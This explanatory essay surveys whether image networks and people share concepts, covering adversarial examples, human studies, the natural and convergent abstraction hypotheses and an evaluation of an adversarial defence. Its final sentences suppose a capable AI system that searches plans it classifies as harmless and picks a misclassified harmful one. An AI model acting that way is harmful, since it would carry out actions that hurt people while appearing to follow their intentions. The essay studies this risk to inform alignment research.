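Some networks seem to classify images by different criteria than people use. The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations calculated to make a network fail. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations work by changing patterns that really predict what a photograph shows. Many researchers had attributed the failures to quirks of the networks or of limited training data.

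In their simplest case, there are two categories, and the label $y$ is 1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature $f$ gives each image $x$ a number, scaled so that its average over all images is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is also robust if this remains true after the most damaging alteration $\delta$ from a permitted range, such as all changes too small for people to notice:

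$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets only the first condition. It predicts the label in ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to the image can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so it does not favor ears or a tail over an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are enough to recognise objects:

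1. They trained a network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They took each photograph, perhaps of a dog, and altered it very slightly until the network classified it as something else, perhaps a cat.
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with the right labels.

To a person, the new training set looks completely mislabelled. In one version, the researchers picked each image's new category at random. In another, they followed a fixed rule, for example labelling every dog as a cat and every cat as a ship. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs.

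| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned from what people can see in those photographs would have labeled dogs as cats and scored close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the invisible patterns must carry a good deal of information about real objects.

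Eric Wallace objected that the new labels came from a network trained on correct labels, so information about the correct labels could have reached the second network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that the information could only have passed through the non-robust features.

Not all adversarial examples use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some predictive features respond to small patterns that accompany visible features, while others respond to accidents of dataset construction. A faint pattern that accompanies a dog's ears has more to do with dogs than one that comes from a particular camera.

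Using evidence that people can't see doesn't necessarily require a different concept. Someone who could see an extra range of colours might identify finches by a marking invisible to everyone else, and would still mean the same thing by "finch". The networks differ from this person when the evidence conflicts. If a photograph plainly shows a dog but contains faint traces of a cat, an ordinary network labels it a cat. This is good evidence that the network weighs features very differently from people, although nobody knows how people would weigh the traces if they could see them.

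The philosopher Cameron Buckner asks in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) whether we would use these features in our own categories if we could recognise them. Buckner suggests that some may be artefacts, regular patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world, rather than noise or real properties of the objects.

An artefact can carry real information and still mislead people who don't know its cause. For example, the pitch of a train's horn changes as the train passes, and a listener might conclude that the horn itself is changing. A forecaster who understands the cause can use the same effect to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

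The forecaster treats the shift in pitch as evidence about the storm, not as part of what makes it a storm. A standard image classifier has no obvious way to represent this distinction, since it combines all its evidence into one score for each category. Its behaviour on adversarial examples could mean that it has a strange concept of a dog or that it uses strange evidence to identify dogs, and for such a simple system the two descriptions may not differ.

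### Can people predict a network's mistakes?

If networks classified images by criteria entirely unlike people's, people should be unable to guess their mistakes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments, each with at least 200 people. Many of the images were "fooling images", apparently meaningless patterns that a CNN confidently classifies as an object, such as a golden blob classified as a bagel.

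In most of the experiments, the researchers told people that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name it gave. The table shows how many people agreed with the network more often than chance, and how many images had above-chance agreement.

| Images | Choice | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | The network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
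| Abstract patterns | The network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| Abstract patterns, with people giving their own answer | 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| Coloured static | Which of 8 images fits a label | 81% | 100% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Which other digit it resembles | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | The network's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
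| 3D objects with a misleading surface | The network's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

These percentages make the agreement look stronger than it was, because someone who did slightly better than chance counts as much as someone who was always right. In the first experiment, people chose the network's label 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Colour alone could explain some of that, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than like most random alternatives. The experiment with the network's top two labels was harder, because people had to choose between a bagel and a pretzel for the blob. Agreement was lower there but still well above chance.

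Zhou and Firestone suggest that the answer format makes the networks look stranger than they are. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. A standard classifier must choose a label from its list, so it cannot say that the blob resembles a bagel but isn't one. A vision-language model, which can answer freely, could help test this. If it described the blob as a golden ring, the format would probably explain the older networks' answers, but if it still called the blob a bagel, the format would explain less.

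The experiments do not rebut Ilyas and colleagues' argument, however, because the alterations they used are visible to people. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher tiny changes spread over every pixel. They attribute this difficulty to the limits of eyesight and screens, not to people's concepts. Some of these changes are too small to alter any pixel on an ordinary monitor. These limits explain why people ignore such patterns, but not why the patterns cause a network to misclassify a clearly visible dog.

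### Where a duck becomes a rabbit

Two newer studies look beyond whether an answer is right or wrong. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used pictures with no right answer, in the spirit of the famous drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Their image generator, Stable Diffusion, turns a text description into a list of numbers and draws a picture from it. The researchers mixed the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit":

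$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\, e_{\text{duck}} + \alpha\, e_{\text{rabbit}}$$

They made 300 pictures with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7, at six settings of how strictly the generator follows the description. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight networks trained on ImageNet, including CNNs and a vision transformer, classified the same pictures. For each observer, Hu and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers:

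$$P(\text{rabbit}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\alpha - b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the mixture at which the observer is equally likely to give either answer, and $\beta$ measures how sharply the answers change around $b$. At a middle setting of the generator, people switched to "rabbit" at a mixture of 0.48, the vision transformer at about 0.46 and ResNet-50 at about 0.42. Across all settings, every network's boundary was closer to the duck end than people's, so the networks answered "rabbit" for pictures that people tended to call ducks. The difference was similar but smaller for pictures between an elephant and a rabbit, although AlexNet leaned towards "elephant".

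Most networks also switched more sharply than people. But many of the reported slopes lie outside their own confidence intervals, so their exact values are doubtful.

The gap between people and networks matters more than either group's distance from the midpoint of 0.5, which marks an equal mixture of two lists of numbers and is not a correct answer. The answer format might explain part of this gap. ImageNet has no general duck category, so Hu and colleagues used its two narrow ones, drake and red-breasted merganser. A generated duck that resembles neither would get a low duck score, which would push the answer towards "rabbit". The two elephant categories cover elephants much better, which may be why the difference was smaller there.

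Even a real shift of this size would be weak evidence of a different concept, because two people can disagree about exactly where red becomes orange and still share the concept of red.

### Which way the confusions run

An observer may mistake cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. Psychologists have long studied such asymmetries in people, who judge an ellipse to be more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) looked for asymmetric errors in the answers that people and networks gave to the twelve kinds of degraded image from 2018.

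If $C_{ij}$ is the share of images from category $i$ that an observer places in category $j$, the asymmetry between the two categories is $|C_{ij} - C_{ji}|$. An observer who labels 10% of cat images as dogs and 4% of dog images as cats has an asymmetry of 6 percentage points for that pair. The sixteen categories form 120 pairs. The table shows how many pairs had any asymmetry and the average asymmetry in those pairs.

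| Observer | Pairs with an asymmetry | Average size in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 4.2 |
| All networks together | 54% | 14.1 |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 50% | 3.0 |
| Networks trained on a mixture of distortions | 58% | 2.5 |

People had weak asymmetries across many pairs, while the networks as a whole had strong ones in fewer pairs. Each person's average asymmetry was also far below that of the standard CNNs, so averaging over people does not explain why the human asymmetries were weak. Fifteen newer networks, tested on the 2021 images, differed from people in the same way, including CLIP and others whose error consistency with people is relatively high. Networks with high error consistency can still differ from people in their asymmetries because that measure ignores which wrong answer an observer gives.

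Caglar and colleagues also simulated observers with equal accuracy, and found that the answers of those with many weak asymmetries preserved more information about the true category than the answers of those with a few strong ones. This is plausible, since an observer who answers "bottle" for everything it fails to recognise reveals little about what it saw. In the real data, however, differences in accuracy accounted for most of the relationship between asymmetry and preserved information.

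The number of asymmetric pairs can be misleading because it includes any difference above zero, however small. A network that makes few mistakes will have no confusions for many pairs. The networks trained on distortions were more accurate than people, so their lower count may partly reflect fewer mistakes. But their errors were also more concentrated than people's in a comparison that accounted for the number of mistakes. The networks' most common wrong category exceeded its expected share of the errors by 0.281, compared with 0.086 for people.

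The strong asymmetries mostly disappeared in networks trained on distortions, which suggests that they come more from unfamiliar images than from a fixed concept of what belongs in each category. The category that attracted the most errors also changed from one distortion to the next, much more for networks than for people. This also suggests that the concepts are not the main cause, because a network that simply had a broader concept of a bottle than people do should mistake other objects for bottles under every kind of distortion.

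## What the gap says about whether people and AI systems converge on the same concepts

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have a practical reason to care whether networks share our concepts. People express instructions and values in human concepts, so a system with different concepts could follow them by its own categories and still not do what people meant. For example, if a household robot recognises dogs by their fur and is told to keep the dog off the sofa, it may remove a sheepskin rug and leave a hairless dog there.

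Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to give the systems human values. A young child believes a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult will therefore disagree about what a fair share is, even if both want to be fair.

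People and AI systems can use the same word without sharing the same concept. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. They also recall the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and pointing at more rabbits would not show which one the speaker means.

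### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some researchers expect AI systems to learn human concepts largely on their own. The best-known version of this idea is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed.

An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary that leaves out most of a thing's detail but keeps whatever helps to predict its effects elsewhere. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict how it will turn the rest of a machine. If $X$ is the full state of the gear, $Y$ is something it affects at a distance and $f(X)$ is the summary, a good abstraction satisfies, at least approximately:

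$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

The same summary should work for many different choices of $Y$. An astronomer can treat a star as a single point with a mass, which helps predict the path of every planet around it.

The hypothesis makes three claims:

1. The physical world abstracts well, so that short summaries of most systems contain nearly everything that matters far away from them.
2. The concepts people use in everyday thought and language are summaries of this kind.
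3. A wide variety of learners will converge on roughly the same summaries.

The third claim could be false even if the first two are true, because there might be good summaries of the world that many learners never find. In a weaker version, there is a fairly small set of useful abstractions, and different learners may pick different ones from it.

Texture bias looks like evidence against convergence, since people recognize objects mostly by shape. Supporters of the convergence hypothesis can reply that this bias is a stage weaker models pass through. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat stronger ones rely on confused concepts because they can't yet represent the right ones, and models near human ability use concepts much like ours.

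In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah predicts that AI systems will become easier to interpret as they start to use human concepts. Shah thinks much more intelligent systems will probably find better concepts that are alien to us, but guesses that systems ten times more intelligent than people would still mostly use concepts we can understand.

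This account risks explaining every possible result. If a network's concepts differ from ours, a supporter can say either that the network is too weak to have found ours or that it is strong enough to have gone beyond them. Testing the account would require saying in advance how capable a network must be before its concepts should match ours. The account does make a more specific prediction about video.

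### Does learning from video favour shape?

People learn to see by watching things move, turn and come closer, not from unrelated still photographs. When a tiger leaps at someone, its large approaching shape is more useful to notice than the texture of its fur. Networks trained on video might therefore rely more on shape than networks trained on stills.

Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on unlabeled video in *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*. Their method, VITO, takes two frames from the same clip, up to about two and a half seconds apart, and trains the network to represent them similarly and to represent frames from other clips differently. The network also learns which parts of each frame are likely to reappear in the other, and gives those parts more weight.

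One of their tests used frames from videos in which an object becomes harder to recognise over time. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the clearest frame and at the largest shift in time.

| Training | Clearest frame | Largest time shift |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs with labels | 67.7 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet and repainted photographs | 68.4 | 51.7 |
| Video, VIVI method | 57.9 | 36.5 |
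| Video, CycleCon method | 50.4 | 30.1 |
| Video, VITO method | 70.6 | 57.2 |

VITO did best, but the two older video methods did much worse than ordinary training on photographs. Results were also mixed on images that favour the use of shape. VITO's answers on these were relatively consistent with people's, but R3M, another network trained on video, did poorly.

Video alone is not enough, and VITO's success may not come mainly from motion. Parthasarathy and colleagues chose clips to match the ImageNet categories and used an ImageNet classifier to discard about three quarters of them. They also recommend larger random crops than usual, covering at least 40% of a frame. Hermann and colleagues had found that larger crops raise shape bias even when a network trains on stills. A fair test of the prediction would train one network on the clips and another on unrelated stills from the same clips,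 using the same crops for both.

### Should shared concepts produce shared failures?

If the world determines which concepts a good learner acquires, one might expect people and networks to fail on the same images. By the late 2010s, networks were about as accurate as people on ImageNet, yet they made odd mistakes on other natural photographs. Some were understandable, such as mistaking a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion, but many were not.

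A defender of natural abstractions can answer that the networks' high-level concepts are bad. Image networks do develop detectors for edges, curves and colours that make sense to people. On this view, their stranger concepts of whole objects work on ImageNet only because the collection is so narrow, and better training should replace them with concepts more like ours.

If networks have poor concepts because they lack data or some other resource, young children should have similarly poor concepts and make similar mistakes. If children make different mistakes, concepts do not all lie on a single scale from worse to better, and learners of equal ability may sort the world in quite different ways. Even a few such differences could make a system hard to understand.

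#### Children and distorted images

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, collected the evidence needed for this argument, though they were asking whether human robustness comes from long experience. They tested 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, along with nine adults. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. Participants then pointed to one of the usual sixteen icons on a sheet, with no time limit.

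The experimenters presented the task as training to become a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide. One group saw photographs with salt-and-pepper noise on up to 35% of the pixels, and was told that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the photographs. Another group saw pictures distorted to look smeared, as if left in the rain. A third group saw cue-conflict images.

Children aged four to six were less accurate than adults even on undistorted pictures, but distortion reduced both groups' accuracy by nearly the same proportion. The children were less accurate overall largely because they did badly on particular categories. They recognised only 36% of the undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did almost as well as adults on cars and airplanes. Their shape bias was 0.88, and no age group scored much above 0.97.

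The errors are the most direct evidence on whether people and AI systems converge on the same concepts. On noisy images, error consistency averaged 0.361 between people of different ages and 0.127 between people and the five networks tested. The youngest children still tended to fail on the same pictures as adults, even though they were clearly less accurate, which limits how high their consistency with adults could be.

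The networks also failed in different ways from one another. Consistency between them averaged no more than 0.18 at any noise level, perhaps because their training sets ranged from 1.3 million to 3.6 billion images.

These figures are fairly rough. Each experiment had only three adults, and some comparisons between two observers used as few as 20 images. To avoid frustrating the children, the experimenters left out photographs that fewer than two adults had recognised in earlier studies. This probably made the test easier for people than for networks. All five networks were CNNs from 2022 or earlier, and none was a vision-language model.

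Huber and colleagues also describe an unpublished study by Ayzenberg and Lourenco in which children aged four and five beat two CNNs on altered images. This supports the finding on accuracy but is weaker evidence about whether children and networks make the same mistakes.

#### How much have children seen?

Four-year-olds may not be a good example of a learner with little data, because they have already seen a great deal. Huber and colleagues estimated how much from the number of fixations, the pauses between eye movements. Young children make about 2.6 fixations per second, or roughly 200 million by age five if they are awake twelve hours a day. The two networks trained on ImageNet had processed about as many images, counting repeats, but were 15% to 30% less robust.

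The network with the largest training set, SWAG, was about as robust as adolescents aged 13 to 15. It had processed 7.2 billion images, while the adolescents had made at most about 779 million fixations.

The comparison depends on what counts as an image. If we counted 60 frames per second instead of fixations, ten years of twelve-hour days would come to about 9.5 billion frames, more than SWAG had processed. Fixations seem the better measure because most of those frames are nearly identical to the ones before them. But slightly different views of one cup may also teach something that thousands of photographs of different cups do not.

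#### What the children's errors rule out

The results make it hard to believe that older networks simply had the concepts of a young child. They are weaker evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Children and adults have the same kind of eyes and brain and live in the same surroundings, so they would probably make similar errors whether or not their concepts were natural. The hypothesis was also defended on the grounds that ImageNet is narrow, and a child's experience is limited in quite different ways.

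The children may also have been too old to reveal an early stage. Huber and colleagues cite research showing that, in their first two years, children move from recognising objects by local features to recognising them by overall shape. Around the same time, they begin to use shape to decide which new objects a word applies to. Networks that rely on local features might therefore resemble a one-year-old more than a four-year-old. Asking children to point to icons can't test this, but measuring where infants look might.

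### Does scale remove the difference?

The vision transformer ViT-22B came close to people in shape bias, which led to disagreement about the cause. If shape bias rises as networks grow, this supports the idea that stronger learners approach human concepts. But designers have known about the cue-conflict test since 2018, and they may have changed their networks and training in ways that raised the score while also making the networks larger. In that case, the higher score is much weaker evidence of what larger networks learn by themselves.

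Results from other networks suggest that size is not the main factor. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* compared two CLIP models trained on the same 80 million images, and the larger one had the lower shape bias, 0.54 against 0.63. The larger model also cut images into smaller patches, which may have made fine texture easier to use, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size either. In the same study, further training at a higher resolution made CLIP rely more on texture.

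A network also does not need to be huge to have a strong shape bias. The training schedule in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* could make an ordinary ResNet-50 slightly more shape-biased than ViT-22B. The schedule deliberately trained networks towards shape, but it changed how they grouped pictures internally as well as their shape-bias score. Networks trained on it grouped pictures mainly by the abstract shape shown, while an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one grouped them mainly by scene.

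Optimizing for the measure can therefore do more than raise the score, but it doesn't always, as Kim and colleagues found with adversarial training. A rising score is stronger evidence of convergence when other measures rise too. ViT-22B's score is weaker evidence because its errors were not unusually human-like.

Researchers would have to train networks that differ only in size to separate the effects of scale from those of design, and measure error consistency as well as shape bias. If both rose with size without anyone trying to increase them, that would be good evidence that larger networks come to classify images as people do.

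### When should different learners agree?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that shared concepts come almost entirely from similarities between the learners rather than from the world. Two systems are likely to converge only if they have similar senses, surroundings, goals, and limits on memory and computing power. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue, no matter how many images of the sky it records.

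The essay illustrates the role of goals with a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. A program can move a cursor and flip the colour of the pixel under it. One program earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, and another for a white rim around a black centre. If both programs have to be short, they can't list an action for every pixel. The first will probably develop something like the concept of a top half, and the second something like the concept of a rim, even though they have the same world, senses and memory.

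An ImageNet classifier differs from a person in all four ways. It learns only from still photographs, receives the whole image in equal detail, has no body to feed or protect, and is trained only to choose among 1,000 labels. Many of those labels are dog breeds, which fur helps to tell apart, so the classifier's texture bias may reflect its training task more than any general fact about learning.

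A defender of the hypothesis, replying to the essay, agrees that the surroundings have to be mostly the same but rejects the other conditions. The defender argues that differences in senses and goals should matter less as systems become more capable across many tasks. For example, people cannot see infrared light or radio waves but still came to need concepts of them. A narrow system may use only some of the natural abstractions, while a general one needs nearly all of them. The defender accepts that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general systems failed to converge because they had different goals or limits.

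This makes the hypothesis testable, but it also makes the failures of ImageNet classifiers weak evidence against it. The most capable general-purpose models are a better test. In the 2026 comparison on silhouettes, the few models that were more accurate than people and also made human-like errors were all proprietary, which fits the prediction that stronger systems converge. But people produced much of those models' training data, so the models could have learned human concepts from people rather than from the world.

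### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

According to a newer proposal, the convergent abstraction hypothesis of May 2026, different learners often arrive at similar concepts, but this does not prove that the concepts are features of the world. The proposal is based on an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both had to move quickly through water, although their ancestors looked very different. The similarity also depends on both having a spine, since squid, which hunt in the same sea without one, are shaped quite differently.

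People and AI systems may converge on the same concepts because they face similar pressures, especially to describe a complicated world compactly. Treating an apple as one object with a position and a speed takes far less memory than tracking each of its atoms. But the exact concept may depend on the learner's design and training, so two learners could agree on nearly every ordinary apple and still disagree about unusual ones.

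On ordinary images, the two hypotheses predict much the same thing. Their predictions differ more when someone changes a network's design or searches for cases of disagreement. An adversarial attack is such a search, so it tests whether a network's concept matches ours more stringently than blur or noise, which alter every image in the same way regardless of what the network has learned.

#### A classifier that uses several resolutions

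The main visual example for the convergent abstraction hypothesis comes from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted a classifier that agrees with people even when an attacker is looking for disagreements, and they took some of their ideas from human eyesight. An eye constantly makes tiny movements and sees the same object at different levels of sharpness, while a standard classifier gets one sharp, still picture.

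Their classifier works like this:

1. It makes four copies of a 32-by-32-pixel image, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and enlarges the smaller ones to the original size.
2. It shifts each copy slightly, adds noise, and changes the contrast and colour a little.
3. A ResNet-152 processes all four copies together.
4. Separate classifiers read the network's intermediate layers, and each scores every category.
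5. A rule called CrossMax combines the scores.

CrossMax is meant to stop a few fooled layers from deciding the answer. Suppose two of ten layers give "car" a score of 30 and the other eight give it 0, while all ten give "dog" a score of 5. Averaging would pick car, 6 to 5. CrossMax first adjusts the scores so that no layer or category dominates, then uses a middle or near-top score for each category, such as the third highest. Only two layers favour car, so the answer is dog.

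Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, allowing it to change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Accuracy under attack was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. These accuracies are high for networks that had not trained on attacked images.

The changes that did fool the classifier often made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, an attack added a dark contour and made the white of the cloud look like snow. Supporters of the convergent abstraction hypothesis take this to mean that a network trained on ordinary images can learn human-like concepts of clouds and mountains if it is designed to work across several scales.

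#### Stronger attacks

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that most of the measured robustness came from weaknesses in the attacks. An attack program repeatedly calculates which small pixel changes would increase the classifier's error and makes them. The classifier's random changes and the CrossMax rule made these calculations unreliable, so the attacks missed changes that would have caused errors. Researchers call this gradient masking.

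Zhang and colleagues got around it by averaging each calculation over many random versions of the image. They also designed their changes against a copy of the classifier that used a simple average instead of CrossMax, then tried them on the original. The table gives percentage accuracy on 100 test images from each collection.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
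| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Best of the stronger attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

They tested the publicly released version, which is why its scores under AutoAttack differ slightly from the original ones.

An earlier version of their evaluation put accuracy close to zero, but it contained an error. Each round of the attack started from the previous round's altered image, so the changes could grow to twenty times the permitted limit. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, documented the error and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the classifier. The figures in the table come from the corrected attacks. An accuracy of 14% or a little over 20% is still far below the original 48%.

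Fort also argues that the standard measure underrates a classifier that sees images as people do. It counts every changed answer as a failure, on the assumption that small changes to an image never alter what a person sees. Fort showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled the classifier, a house altered to look like a road and a sea altered to look like a mountain, and most people gave the classifier's answer. Fort's point is a good one, but the audience saw only two tiny images and chose from a short list of categories. When Zhang and colleagues looked at the changes their own attacks had found, only some made sense to them.

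The classifier is therefore a poor example of a network with human-like concepts. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose failures look meaningful to people will also be robust. Zhang and colleagues showed that meaningful-looking failures do not guarantee robustness, and they point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, that also produced interpretable changes but had little robustness. Using several resolutions may bring some of a network's features closer to ours, but an attacker can still find many images on which the network and people disagree.

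The failure fits the broader warning in the convergent abstraction hypothesis that two learners can agree on ordinary cases and disagree on difficult ones. It does not refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a defender would not expect a narrow classifier trained on tiny pictures to have found the best concepts.

### From naming objects to judging harm and consent

Most concepts that matter for values are much harder to test than "dog" or "bicycle". Objects have visible boundaries, appear in billions of photographs, and have names that people mostly agree on. Whether a patient has consented to an operation, for example, depends on what they understood and whether they felt able to refuse, which a photograph of them signing a form might not show.

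How closely a system agrees with people on object names, even in badly degraded images, is therefore weak evidence of whether it shares our concept of consent. A model that mistakes a dog in a noisy image for a bear may still judge cases of consent much as people do, since it will have learned about consent mainly from text.

People also disagree more about what counts as harm or consent than about what counts as a dog. Rane and colleagues say that shared experience is often not enough to give two people the same concept of love or democracy, and that people resolve these differences partly by talking. They want AI systems to adjust their concepts in conversation too. They consider training on human ratings of a model's answers a start, but it targets the model's behaviour, and we do not know whether it gives the model human-like concepts.

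The natural abstraction hypothesis is compatible with this difficulty. Its supporters tend to be more confident that AI systems will learn the concepts human values refer to, such as people, pain and freedom, than that they will learn the values themselves. A system could share our concept of pain but give pain a different weight when deciding whether an action counts as harm.

The methods used for images may carry over to other concepts better than the results do. A test of the concept of consent could include borderline cases as well as obvious ones, and compare a model's disagreements with people to people's disagreements with each other. It should also search for cases the model gets wrong, because a capable AI system may do the same without anyone intending it. If a system searches millions of plans it classifies as harmless for the one that best achieves its goal, it may well pick one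 of the rare plans it has misclassified.
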